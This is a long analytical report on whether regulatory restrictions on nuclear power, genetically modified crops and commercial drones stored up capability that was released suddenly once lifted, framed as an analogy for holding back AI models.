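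One of the ten resembles the release of stored progress. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could fly far enough to cross without stopping. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a prize for the first non-stop flight but suspended it during the First World War. Soon after the war, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years. Grace attributes the jump mainly to the earlier limit on range. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 mph, and if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Because aeroplanes lacked the range to cross until 1919, their gradual gains in speed entered the transatlantic record all at once.

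## Did holding back nuclear power store up capability?

American utilities ordered more than 200 nuclear plants in the 1960s and early 1970s. They later cancelled over 100 of them, and they ordered no new ones between 1978 and the late 2000s. Engineers kept designing better reactors during the gap, but the first reactors built after it cost about as much and took about as long to build as the last ones before it. If those better designs had stored up capability, the new reactors should have been much cheaper or quicker to build.

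### Why American utilities stopped building

GAO's *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989) reports that nuclear plants operating by 1970 had cost about $200 per kilowatt of capacity, and that even the larger ones took only about five years to build. Demand for electricity was growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years, and utilities ordered reactors to keep up. The oil embargo of 1973 and a recession followed. Demand grew by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, and utilities cancelled 91 nuclear plants in that decade.

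*Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the US Energy Information Administration, lists the reasons utilities gave for the first 100 cancellations, often several for one reactor. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to about half of them. Trouble raising money contributed to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37, though never as the only reason. In 18 cases another source of power had come to look cheaper, and in six a state had refused permission.

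These causes made one another worse. Interest rates reached about 16% in 1979 and 21% in 1980. At 16%, a utility that had borrowed $2.3 billion owed about $1 million a day in interest. Each month of delay therefore cost it about $30 million, whether the delay came from a new rule, a lawsuit or its own mistakes. GAO reports that some utilities paid over $1 million a day.

Regulation of nuclear power grew. Federal regulators had 11 guides to their licensing requirements in 1970 and about 370 by January 1989. A 1971 court ruling required utilities to file environmental impact statements. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued new rules for every plant, including unfinished ones.

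In 1971 Georgia Power planned four reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia for about $1.3 billion. It suspended work in 1974, when its finances and expected demand weakened, and cancelled two of the reactors. By 1989 it expected the remaining two to cost almost $9 billion. The company attributed $2.2 billion of that, about a quarter, to new regulation. An audit for the state found that better management could have cut the construction time of the first reactor from 102 months to 82.

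On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. It injured nobody, but the regulator stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and demanded changes at plants that were already running or under construction. People still disagree about how much of the industry's decline the accident explains. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, points out that about a third of the US fleet was under construction at the time, and that delays and costs at those plants then soared. But Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The accident made unfinished plants far more expensive, but many utilities had already given up on reactors they had planned.

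Public opposition hardened after the accident, and some states came close to a ban. California had passed a law in 1976 that blocked new nuclear sites until the country settled how to reprocess fuel and dispose of waste. In the 1980s, state and local governments held up two finished plants, Seabrook in New Hampshire and Shoreham in New York, partly by refusing to take part in emergency planning.

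But nuclear power is only partly a case of restriction. The federal government never banned new reactors, and weak demand would have stopped many orders even if regulators had repealed every new rule in 1980. Utilities also cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units between 1972 and 1982.

### What kept improving during the gap

Research slowed but didn't stop. In the 1980s Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre, compared new types of reactor that utilities might want to build from 2000. The three main American manufacturers submitted standard designs to the regulator, and the navy kept building reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers. Westinghouse, one of the three, developed the AP1000, which uses natural forces such as gravity to cool itself in an emergency without outside power. Westinghouse applied for approval of the design in 2002 and received it in 2006.

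Much of this work never got past the design stage. GAO found in 1989 that federal funding for improved reactors was low and did not cover building test models. Designers could calculate how a reactor would behave, but they had little chance to learn whether a crew could build it at a reasonable cost.

*Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, counted about 90,000 workers in the industry. Half ran existing reactors, while the rest designed plants or made parts for them and depended on new orders. The office warned suppliers to prepare for three to five years without an order, possibly followed by five or more years with few or none, but the gap lasted about 30 years.

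The people who ran the reactors had steady work and got better at it. By 1988, the industry's own count of significant safety events had fallen to about a quarter of its 1981 level. Reactors still had plenty of room to improve, since from 1985 to 1987 the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin produced 87% of its expected output while Oyster Creek in New Jersey produced only 50%. The average US reactor produced under 60% of its full output in 1980 and nearly 90% in 2000. Nuclear power supplied about 20% of American electricity in 1988 and still supplied nearly 19% in 2023, even though the country by then used far more electricity and had fewer reactors.

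Operators could use each improvement as soon as they made it, so these gains reached the public gradually and left nothing to release later.

### Would reactors have become cheaper without the restrictions?

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They compared overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. They found that costs rose far more steeply in the United States than elsewhere and fell in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) also covered seven countries and found that costs fell rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then began to rise rapidly as construction stalled, which would mean that the world missed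 out on decades of cheaper reactors.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler rejected that reading in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*. Overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large expense for a plant that takes ten years to build. Only South Korea's costs fell in the modern era, and its nuclear utility supplied those figures without an independent audit. The early fall in American costs came from small demonstration reactors and from plants that manufacturers sold between 1964 and 1967 under turnkey contracts, which promise the buyer a finished plant. Koomey and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from either group about the larger reactors that followed.

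That criticism also weakens Heninger's remark, in the AI Impacts search for overhangs, that nuclear advocates don't expect costs to return to their old trend. The trend is a line through American costs from 1963 to 1966, and if it had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper than they are. Because it is based on four unusual years and implies a price below the cost of the concrete, advocates had good reason to ignore it, whether or not restrictions store up capability.

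France kept building reactors with strong political support, one national utility, standard designs and stable regulation. Grubler studied its 58 pressurised-water reactors in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), later published in a journal as *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010). The cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, still more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors, and the average construction time rose from 63 months to 126.

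*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used official French accounts from 2012 and found a smaller cost increase, with costs falling when builders repeated the same size and type of reactor. Koomey and colleagues distrust this result because the accounts leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. But nobody in this dispute denies that France's later, larger designs cost more than its early ones, so we can't assume that American reactors would have become cheap if utilities had kept ordering them.

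*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines why American construction costs rose. Across 107 plants, the overnight cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four main standard designs, so a changing mix of designs can't explain the trend. The paper also divides the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase, and materials, equipment and installation labour caused the rest.

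The team then studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The team attributed about 30% of the rise to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on the site, another 30% or so to research and design changes, and the remaining 40% to falling productivity for other reasons, such as crews waiting for tools and materials. These shares depend on the team's judgement about what caused each change. The containment also made up only 3% to 4% of the plant's direct cost in 1976 and 1987, so the 30% doesn't measure how much regulation added to the cost of nuclear power overall.

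One design change shows why better research did not make plants cheaper. The AP1000's natural cooling needs air to flow between the steel shell and the concrete around it. Each layer therefore has to support itself, and the steel is five times as thick as in the earlier design. Research improved safety, but a new plant needed more steel and labour.

### What happened when Americans built again

Utilities chose the AP1000 for two new reactors at Vogtle and two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024), the Vogtle pair was supposed to cost $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017, but the reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* puts the final cost at $36.8 billion. The owners of V.C.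 Summer had spent more than $9 billion when they abandoned the two new reactors there in 2017.

Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*, separate the problems of building a new design from those of building after a long break. Work at Vogtle began before the design was complete, and the owners had to request more than 180 licence changes, which could have happened with any new design. Because of the long break, they also had to train engineers and craft workers and find factories to make the parts, some of which arrived with defects.

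The plants that opened in 1987 cost an average of $3,776 per kilowatt (roughly $10,000 in 2023 prices), up from $388 in the early 1970s. Spangler and colleagues put Vogtle 3 and 4 at about $11,000 per kilowatt, excluding interest. The two figures may not cover exactly the same expenses, but the industry seems to have resumed building at close to the price at which it had stopped. Vogtle's third reactor also took about as long as its first. The first opened 16 years after Georgia Power started the project, and the third opened about 14 years after work began on its site.

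Workers regained some of the lost skill quickly. The Department of Energy's *5 Ways the U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Is Evolving in 2024* (2024) estimates that Unit 4 cost about 20% less to build than Unit 3, and that the project trained more than 30,000 workers. But no other reactor was under construction in the United States when Unit 4 opened, so many of those workers had no similar job to go to.

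### South Korea and China kept building

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the study by Lovering and colleagues, suggests why South Korea's costs fell. The country began by importing large, proven reactors and developed its own design only later, and a single company designs, builds, owns and runs its plants. The institute's *Not Dead Yet* describes a similar approach in China, where builders repeat mature designs in long series.

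China also built the AP1000, which makes a useful comparison with Vogtle because its industry had not been through a long break. Spangler and colleagues measured construction from the first structural concrete:

| Reactor | First concrete | Planned time (years) | Actual time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1, China | 2009 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Haiyang 2, China | 2010 | 5 | 8.6 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2013 | 4 | 10–11 |
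| Shidao Bay II-1, China (larger version) | 2019 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

China's experienced nuclear industry took about nine years to build its first AP1000s, almost as long as Vogtle's took. Most of Vogtle's delay therefore probably came from the new design, and the long break may have added only a year or two. The comparison is rough because Westinghouse's bankruptcy and the COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted Vogtle, while Chinese builders had to adapt to new safety standards after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Costs differed much more than construction times. The two reactors at Sanmen cost about $7.3 billion, roughly a fifth as much as Vogtle's two. Lower wages explain part of that difference, but nobody has worked out how much the American loss of skill explains.

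More importantly, China then ordered a second series, and builders reached each stage of construction in 48% less time, on average, than in the first. An American company had designed the reactor, but China was the first to run one, in 2018, and has gained most of the experience of building it. So the long American break did not keep the design off the market for the rest of the world.

### Reactors that only needed switching on

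An idle reactor can return to service because the expensive and difficult work of building it is already done. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stood idle after the accident until 1985. Physics Today reports that it then supplied more than 800,000 homes for decades, until its owner closed it in 2019. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, shut down all five of its working reactors in 1985 over safety concerns and restarted its Sequoyah plant in 1988. By 2024, American companies were planning to reopen retired reactors, including the one at Three Mile Island, according to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024).

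Japan did this on a much larger scale. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and for almost two years from September 2013 it ran none of them. Sendai 1 restarted in August 2015 under new safety rules. By the end of 2024 Japan had restarted only 14 reactors, because each needed the regulator's approval and usually the consent of local politicians, and some faced lawsuits. The reactors could have returned to service much sooner if permission had come faster.

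Seabrook and Shoreham are even closer to the case of a finished but unreleased AI model. Shoreham's owner gave it up before it ever opened commercially. Seabrook received its full licence in 1990 and was selling power within months. That added a whole plant's output to the grid almost at once, but the plant was a 1970s design. A reactor doesn't improve while its licence is pending, whereas an AI developer can train a better model in the meantime and release that one instead.

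### Has anyone really lifted the restrictions?

One objection is that the United States never ended its restrictions on nuclear power, so we can't tell from the disappointing results at Vogtle what would happen if it did. This objection has considerable merit, since the rules accumulated over decades and no single repeal could have removed them.

Regulators tried to simplify licensing. Utilities had long complained that they needed one permit to build a plant and another to run it, which let opponents challenge a plant again after the utility had spent billions on it. GAO recommended in 1989 that Congress consider a single-step process, and Vogtle 3 and 4 were the first reactors to complete one. But a single licence works well only if the design is finished, and Vogtle's wasn't. Regulators had also added a rule requiring new plants to withstand an aircraft impact.

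Utility Dive (2024) reports that Congress has since passed the ADVANCE Act, which directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors more efficiently, and that TerraPower was building a reactor in Wyoming that uses a coolant other than water. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. These changes are too recent to have affected the cost of a finished plant.

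So we can't learn from the American case what a complete repeal would do to prices. We can learn that in the years before a repeal, designs improved but the ability to build them declined. The case also suggests that the benefits of a repeal would arrive slowly. In a moderate forecast by Spangler and colleagues, the next pair of AP1000s in the United States would take seven years to build and cost $10,000 per kilowatt. The second pair would take six years and cost $7,800, and the third would take five and a half years and cost $6,200. These projections, which the team calls academic, assume that companies keep building without long breaks.

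Someone who believes that good designs have piled up unused could accept that forecast. Growth would be slow while the industry rebuilt and faster afterward, as it was in China. But that recovery would be gradual. Even if a utility had started building the next pair of reactors on the day the ADVANCE Act became law, construction would take seven years, so the pair would not open until 2031.

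## What happened when bans on genetically modified crops were lifted?

A farmer can switch to a new seed in one season without new land or machinery, so if stored capability ever arrives all at once, farming is a likely place to see it. Genetically modified (GM) crops spread across much of the land in India and Brazil in the decade after they became legal, but farmers in both countries had already begun planting them illegally, and growers abroad had used the same technology since the 1990s. In the European Union, the Philippines and Kenya, lifting a ban led to almost no new planting of GM crops.

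### Why governments separated research from planting

Breeders make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting a gene, often from another species, in the laboratory. The two main kinds are Bt crops and herbicide-tolerant crops. Bt crops carry a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, and produce a protein that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

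A few plants in a fenced plot are unlikely to spread their genes or enter the food supply, but a crop on a million farms could do both. Many governments therefore allowed research and small trials but restricted deployment by requiring separate approval for sale. In India, one committee oversees research and small field trials and another decides on large-scale release, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Genetic Engineering Approval Committee Meets on Bt. Cotton* (2001).

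Each country decided for itself whether to ban genetically modified crops, so we can compare countries that banned a crop with countries that never did.

### India's cotton

In 1997, the Indian seed company Mahyco began safety tests of Bt cotton containing a gene from the American company Monsanto. When it applied for approval in June 2001, the committee told it to repeat its field trials. Later that year the government learned that another company, Navbharat Seeds, was already selling Bt cotton as ordinary seed. Navbharat had done so for at least three seasons before the first approval, according to BioSpectrum India.

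Farmers in the state of Gujarat were growing Navbharat's cotton on nearly 11,000 acres. The committee ordered the state to uproot and burn it, but farmers had already picked the crop twice. Two weeks later, the committee told the state to buy the remaining cotton and destroy the seeds, but the illegal varieties kept spreading.

In 2002 the committee approved three of Mahyco's hybrids for three years in six states. Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha (2011), in *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India*, estimated how much land was planted with legal and illegal seed. The percentages below assume 9 million hectares of cotton every year, although the true area varied between about 8 and 9.5 million.

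| Year | Legal Bt cotton (million ha) | Illegal Bt cotton (million ha) | Legal share of crop | Legal and illegal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.03 | 0.04 | under 1% | 1% |
| 2003 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1% | 4% |
| 2004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6% | 14% |
| 2005 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 14% | 37% |
| 2006 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 42% | 61% |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 69% | 82% |
| 2008 | 7.6 | no estimate | 84% | at least 84% |

Approval had little immediate effect. Three years later, legal Bt seed covered only about a seventh of India's cotton crop. It spread much faster after regulators approved more hybrids and states forced down the price. Before 2006, Bt seed cost four times as much as other hybrid seed. That year Andhra Pradesh imposed price controls that halved what the supplier could charge, and other states followed. By 2014, Bt cotton covered almost 95% of the country's cotton land, according to BioSpectrum India.

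The official figures leave out illegal seed, which makes the change look slightly more sudden than it was. The largest one-year rise in the legal share was 28 percentage points, compared with 24 points for all Bt cotton, legal and illegal. By both measures, Bt cotton went from 10% of the crop to 80% in a little over three years. Counting illegal seed mainly moves that rise about a year earlier. The illegal areas are estimates based partly on industry sources and newspaper reports, so small differences between the two measures are unreliable.

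Ramaswami and colleagues argue that the government could have stopped the illegal trade. Farmers who save seed from a hybrid get weaker plants the next year, so they must keep buying from specialists who cross the parent plants by hand. These specialists were far fewer than the cotton farmers, and state governments had the power to raid them. But the seed was popular, and politicians had little to gain by taking it away.

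The same has happened with herbicide-tolerant cotton, which India had not approved. Genetic Literacy Project's *With India dragging its feet on approving insect resistant Bt GMO corn* (2022) puts this illegal seed at nearly a fifth of the GM cotton seed market. If India legalised this cotton, many growers would continue planting a crop they already knew.

### Did India's cotton yields jump?

Yield is a better test than uptake of what the new seed could do, and India's cotton yields rose abruptly. Gruere and Sun (2012), in *Measuring the Contribution of Bt Cotton Adoption to India's Cotton Yields Leap*, report that yields rose in an almost straight line from 1950 to nearly 300 kilograms per hectare in 2002. Four years later the average was above 500. Even if yields had started from zero in 1950, they would have gained less than six kilograms a year before 2002. The later gain of 200 kilograms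 therefore equalled at least 35 years of earlier progress, well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

But the leap began too early for Bt cotton to explain most of it. In 2003, legal and illegal Bt seed together covered about 4% of the crop. Even if Bt seed had doubled yields there, the national average would have risen by only about 4%. Illegal planting may explain some of the early gains in Gujarat, where it was concentrated, but yields also rose in Maharashtra and Andhra Pradesh when official adoption there was very low.

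Gruere and Sun compared nine states from 1975 to 2009 and attributed 19% of the total growth in yields to Bt cotton. Fertiliser and the spread of hybrid seed also contributed. Kranthi and Stone (2020), in *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India*, attribute even less of the growth to Bt, because yields followed the use of fertiliser and other inputs more closely than they followed Bt adoption. Stone adds, in Springer Nature Communities' *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop*, that farmers were spraying more insecticide in 2003 and 2004, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an insect-resistant plant caused the rise.

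The economist Matin Qaim disagreed. ISAAA's *Bt Cotton Adoption in India Impacts Yields, Profits, and Living Standards* (2020) summarises his reply, which defended the evidence that small farms had gained substantially from the crop. Gruere and Sun also count more than 25 farm surveys with positive results overall. These results can be right for individual farms even if fertiliser and other changes caused most of the jump in India's cotton yields. Most of that jump would probably have happened without Bt approval, although a graph of yields alone would make it look like a clear result of ending the restriction.

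### Brazil's soybeans

In 1996 Argentine farmers began legally planting Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean, which tolerates glyphosate. Brazil's biosafety regulator cleared it in 1998, but a court ruling kept it off the market. According to the news agency IPS, farmers in southern Brazil planted it anyway, using seed smuggled from Argentina. Soybeans were well suited to smuggling because, unlike hybrid cotton, they can be replanted from the previous harvest without losing vigour. *Genetically Engineered Soybeans* (Schnepf, 2003) records complaints from American growers that Argentine and Brazilian farmers gained an unfair advantage by routinely saving the seed.

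By 2003 about 30% of Brazil's soybeans were grown from GM seed, according to the ProTerra Foundation, which sets standards for non-GM crops. Other estimates were lower, including one of 15% to 20% for the 2004–05 season. Even at the lower share, the government could not have destroyed the crop without ruining many farmers.

Brazil legalised GM soybeans in steps. In September 2003 a decree allowed farmers to plant them for one season if they signed an undertaking with the government. eFeedLink's *Brazil's Legalization of GM Soy* (2003) notes that the decree did not allow companies to produce the seed commercially. Monsanto expected to take another two years to grow enough seed for the whole market. The state of Paraná passed its own ban that October, and Congress turned the federal decree into law in December, according to a timeline by Borges (2004). The Biosafety Law of March 2005 created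 a permanent approval process for GM crops. *The institutional and legal environment for GM soy* attributes part of Brazil's slow start to earlier confusion over who was responsible for registering GM crops.

Statistics that counted only legal fields would have shown no GM soybeans in Brazil before the decree and millions of hectares soon after it. Most of that increase would have come from farmers declaring GM soybeans they were already growing. Official figures are therefore much more misleading for Brazil than for India, where illegal planting was still small when the first approval came.

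After 2005, GM soybeans kept spreading in Brazil, and by 2013 they made up more than 90% of the crop. Brazil's pace looks less remarkable next to that of countries that never had a ban. IISD, a research institute, found that herbicide-tolerant soybeans in Argentina went from under 1% of the crop in 1996–97 to over 90% in 2000–01. Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?* gives the American figures.

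| Country | Legal planting began | Early share of soybean crop | Time from legal planting to about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1996 | under 1% in 1996–97 | about 4 years |
| United States | 1996 | 17% in 1997 | about 10 years |
| Brazil | 2003, permanent in 2005 | 15–30% at legalisation | about 8–10 years |

After Brazil's ban ended, the crop spread about as fast as in the United States and more slowly than in Argentina, even though illegal planting had given it a head start. We would expect it to have spread unusually fast if the ban had built up a large store of capability. One reason it didn't is that breeders still had to put the gene into varieties suited to the warmer regions farther north.

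Farmers who had obeyed the ban caught up on several years of foreign progress with one purchase. They were buying essentially the product Argentine farmers had bought in 1996, and no stronger version had been developed during the ban.

### Where lifting a ban changed little

From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops. No law forbade approvals, but several governments refused to support them until the EU tightened its rules on labelling and tracing. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn but did not allow farmers to grow it in Europe. European farmers had no new GM crop to plant until 2010, when the Commission approved Amflora, a potato with starch for industrial use. Its maker, the German company BASF, withdrew it two years later.

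European farmers could plant one insect-resistant GM maize, which the EU had approved in 1998, but they grew it mainly in Spain. In 2015, after ending its general halt, the EU passed a law that let member states ban the planting of crops it had approved. Seventeen countries and parts of two others soon used the law to stop farmers from growing GM maize. Meanwhile, the EU kept importing large amounts of GM soybeans as animal feed, which let livestock farmers benefit from the technology even where crop farmers couldn't.

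Golden Rice was delayed for longer. Its developers added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and announced the first version in 2000. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing. The country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, when the rice had reached at most a small part of the market. Regulation explains only part of the delay, because early versions contained too little beta-carotene and one later version yielded poorly in trials.

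Kenya banned GM food imports in 2012 and lifted the ban in October 2022, during a severe drought. Opponents sued, and a court suspended the decision within weeks. Another court dismissed a challenge in 2023, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal again halted imports and planting while it considered the case. Kenya had a mature product to adopt, since other African countries already grew GM maize, but the repeal did not last long enough for seed companies and farmers to rely on it.

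Lasting approval can also have little effect. ISAAA's *Report Highlights Asia and Oceania Agricultural Biotech Adoption in 2024* (2026) finds persistently low adoption in Indonesia and slowing momentum for insect-resistant aubergine in Bangladesh. In Pakistan and Myanmar, by contrast, GM varieties make up more than 94% of the cotton crop.

### Why some seeds spread so quickly

Genetically modified cotton in India and soybeans in Brazil had several advantages. Farmers elsewhere had already tested these crops at scale, so companies did not have to find out whether they worked outside a laboratory. The new trait came in an ordinary seed that growers could plant with equipment they already owned. Most of the benefit also went to the growers, who decided which seed to plant. Ramaswami and colleagues cite an estimate that Indian growers received about two-thirds of the gains from Bt cotton and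 the seed company received the rest.

Golden Rice had fewer of these advantages. It also comes as a seed, but nobody had grown it commercially elsewhere, and it mainly benefits people who lack vitamin A. Farmers would gain little from planting it unless buyers paid more. That may also be why no illegal market developed for Golden Rice, as one did for Bt cotton.

Illegal planting helped the legal crops spread, because growers could see the results on a neighbour's land. But it was also a sign of strong demand, and such crops would probably have spread quickly anyway, as they did in Argentina without any smuggling. We therefore can't attribute all of the rapid spread after the bans were lifted to illegal planting.

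Illegal planting also influenced Brazil's decision to legalise genetically modified soybeans. When the government acted, the illegal crop was already too widespread to destroy, so the ban ended partly because it had failed. When a ban ends this way, most of the adoption has already happened, so large jumps after legalisation may be rarer than we would otherwise expect. They could be more likely for products that people can't smuggle.

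But leakage can weaken future research. A company earns nothing from illegal copies of its seed, and Ramaswami and colleagues warn that it may respond by keeping newer seeds out of the country. Long approval processes have a similar effect. Mahyco and Monsanto's joint venture spent about $1.8 million before India approved its first cotton. Bayer spent $4 million to $5 million seeking approval for a GM mustard and then gave up, partly because it couldn't tell whether the crop would ever be approved.

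### What became of European research

The restrictions hurt European research much more than seed development in the Americas, where companies could sell their products. In 2003 the European Commission reported that applications for GM field trials in the EU had fallen by 76% since 1998. In its survey of laboratories and companies, 61% of private-sector respondents had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science business from Germany to the United States and stopped developing GM crops solely for the European market.

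Companies cut this research because they doubted they could ever sell the results in Europe, although the EU's halt did not forbid the research itself. European developers' research therefore fell well below its earlier pace. Worldwide, research slowed much less because American companies kept selling GM crops and could fund new ones. If only one country bans a technology, it can later import what others have developed, but if every country had banned GM crops in 1998, there would have been no foreign sales to fund that work.

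### China's slow release

China allowed farmers to grow GM cotton and allowed imports of GM maize and soybeans for feed, but for decades it did not allow farmers to grow GM maize. In 2023 it designated about 267,000 hectares for GM maize, less than 1% of the country's maize area. One industry source called this "a large-scale trial, not a fully fledged commercial release" in ThePrint's *China begins 'large-scale trial' of genetically modified corn in 2.6 lakh hectares*.

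The area has since grown quickly from that small base. *China ramps up GM corn planting* (Chu and Cao, 2025) gives roughly 670,000 hectares for 2024 and reports forecasts of up to 3.3 million for 2025. Feed Strategy's *Global food supply disruptions accelerate GMO adoption* starts from a lower figure, two million hectares, and forecasts four million by 2026. A Chinese investor report, CFi.CN's *大北农转基因玉米放量在即 作物科技兑现驱动估值重估* (2026), forecasts just over 3.3 million hectares in 2026. These forecasts imply that GM maize now makes up about 7% to 9% of China's crop, compared with over 90% in the United States. China's total GM area, which includes cotton, rose by 79% in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026).

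The government controls where farmers may plant the seed and how much companies may sell, and some companies have more seed than they can sell. The government is clearly releasing stored supply gradually, but it is less clear how much capability that supply contains. In some of the first trial areas, yields fell by 10% to 20%, according to Chu and Cao's industry sources. Despite decades of research, companies had put the new genes into varieties that did not suit local conditions, or had rushed seed to market without enough breeding.

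Official figures may be badly misleading here as well. ThePrint cites a 2021 state media report that illegal GM maize covered about 70% of the maize acreage in China's north-east. That region grows roughly a third of the country's maize, so even half the reported share would be about five million hectares, more than the forecasts for legal planting in 2026. The 70% figure may be too high, but if it is anywhere near right, a sudden nationwide approval would increase recorded GM planting more than actual GM planting.

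China also issued ten safety certificates for gene-edited crops in 2023 and 2024, five for soybeans, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing backs gene edited crops in major high tech farming push* (2026). Developers of these crops usually change a plant's existing DNA without adding a gene from another species.

### Europe's next test

The EU has decided to open its market to many gene-edited plants. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced the adoption of the law on 17 June 2026. A coalition of European food and farming groups described the adoption as the end of more than eight years of negotiation, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

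The law treats a plant like a conventional one if its genetic changes are limited in number and could have come from ordinary breeding. Plants with larger changes stay under the existing GM rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the products already on sale or in advanced development outside the EU. European farmers could therefore gain access to several years of foreign crop development at once.

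The release will still be gradual in some respects. The law applies two years after it enters into force, which means July 2028 at the earliest, and breeders will have to adapt foreign plants to European conditions. The lighter rules also exclude plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two traits that spread quickly in Brazil and India.

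## Did commercial drones advance suddenly when flight rules were relaxed?

On 29 August 2016 the United States began letting businesses fly small drones without asking for individual permission. Thousands of people applied for a pilot's certificate within two weeks, but most of the drones they then flew were models hobbyists could already buy. Parcel delivery is a harder test of whether restrictions store up capability, because it needs long flights that the new rule did not allow.

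### From a ban to a general rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, set out its early position in a 2007 notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft without specific authority. Public bodies such as the border patrol applied case by case. Hobbyists could rely on guidance from 1981, which advised them to keep model aircraft below 400 feet. A business needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates, five by then, and these did not allow flights for payment.

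The law therefore depended on the purpose of a flight as well as on the aircraft. A farmer could fly a model aircraft over a field for fun, but an agricultural company could not use the same aircraft to inspect crops for a fee. The FAA issued the notice partly because some companies were already flying commercially and claiming that the hobby guidance covered them.

Congress created a way around the ban in 2012, and the FAA granted the first exemptions to businesses in September 2014, according to Know Before You Fly, a safety campaign for drone users. At first, exemption holders also needed a certificate before each flight. According to a Bard College study, the FAA dropped that requirement in March 2015 for most flights below 200 feet. The next month it issued 178 exemptions, more than three times as many as in the previous five months combined. By 12 August the total was 1,162, many of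 them for filming, farming, selling property and inspecting power lines, UPI (2015) reported. Monthly exemptions peaked at 419 in October 2015, and the FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* eventually listed 5,541.

The general rule, known as Part 107, replaced this process for most small drones in August 2016. Defense.info's *Small Unmanned Air Systems in Civil Airspace* (2020) summarises its main limits: the drone could weigh no more than 55 pounds and had to stay below 400 feet, in daylight and within the pilot's sight. Operators could apply for a waiver from these limits.

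### Who improved drones during the ban

Drone makers had plenty of customers while American businesses waited. In 2007 about 50 American companies, universities and government bodies were working on some 155 designs, and more than 700 unmanned aircraft were flying in Iraq. Hobbyists later became a much larger market. The FAA estimated that they owned about 1.1 million drones at the end of 2016, compared with 42,000 registered for commercial use. It attributed the hobby's growth to falling prices, built-in cameras and ease of use.

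Much of this progress came from abroad. The Chinese company DJI made about 65% of the drone models named in American exemptions, according to an industry analysis reported by Precision Farming Dealer. The FAA estimates that China now controls roughly 90% of the world market for commercial drones.

Over 95% of the commercial fleet consisted of ordinary consumer drones, so a photographer who got a certificate in September 2016 did not gain access to a better machine. In aerial photography, the ban had mainly stopped people from charging for their work. It had stored up almost no capability, because hobbyists already had nearly everything that businesses wanted.

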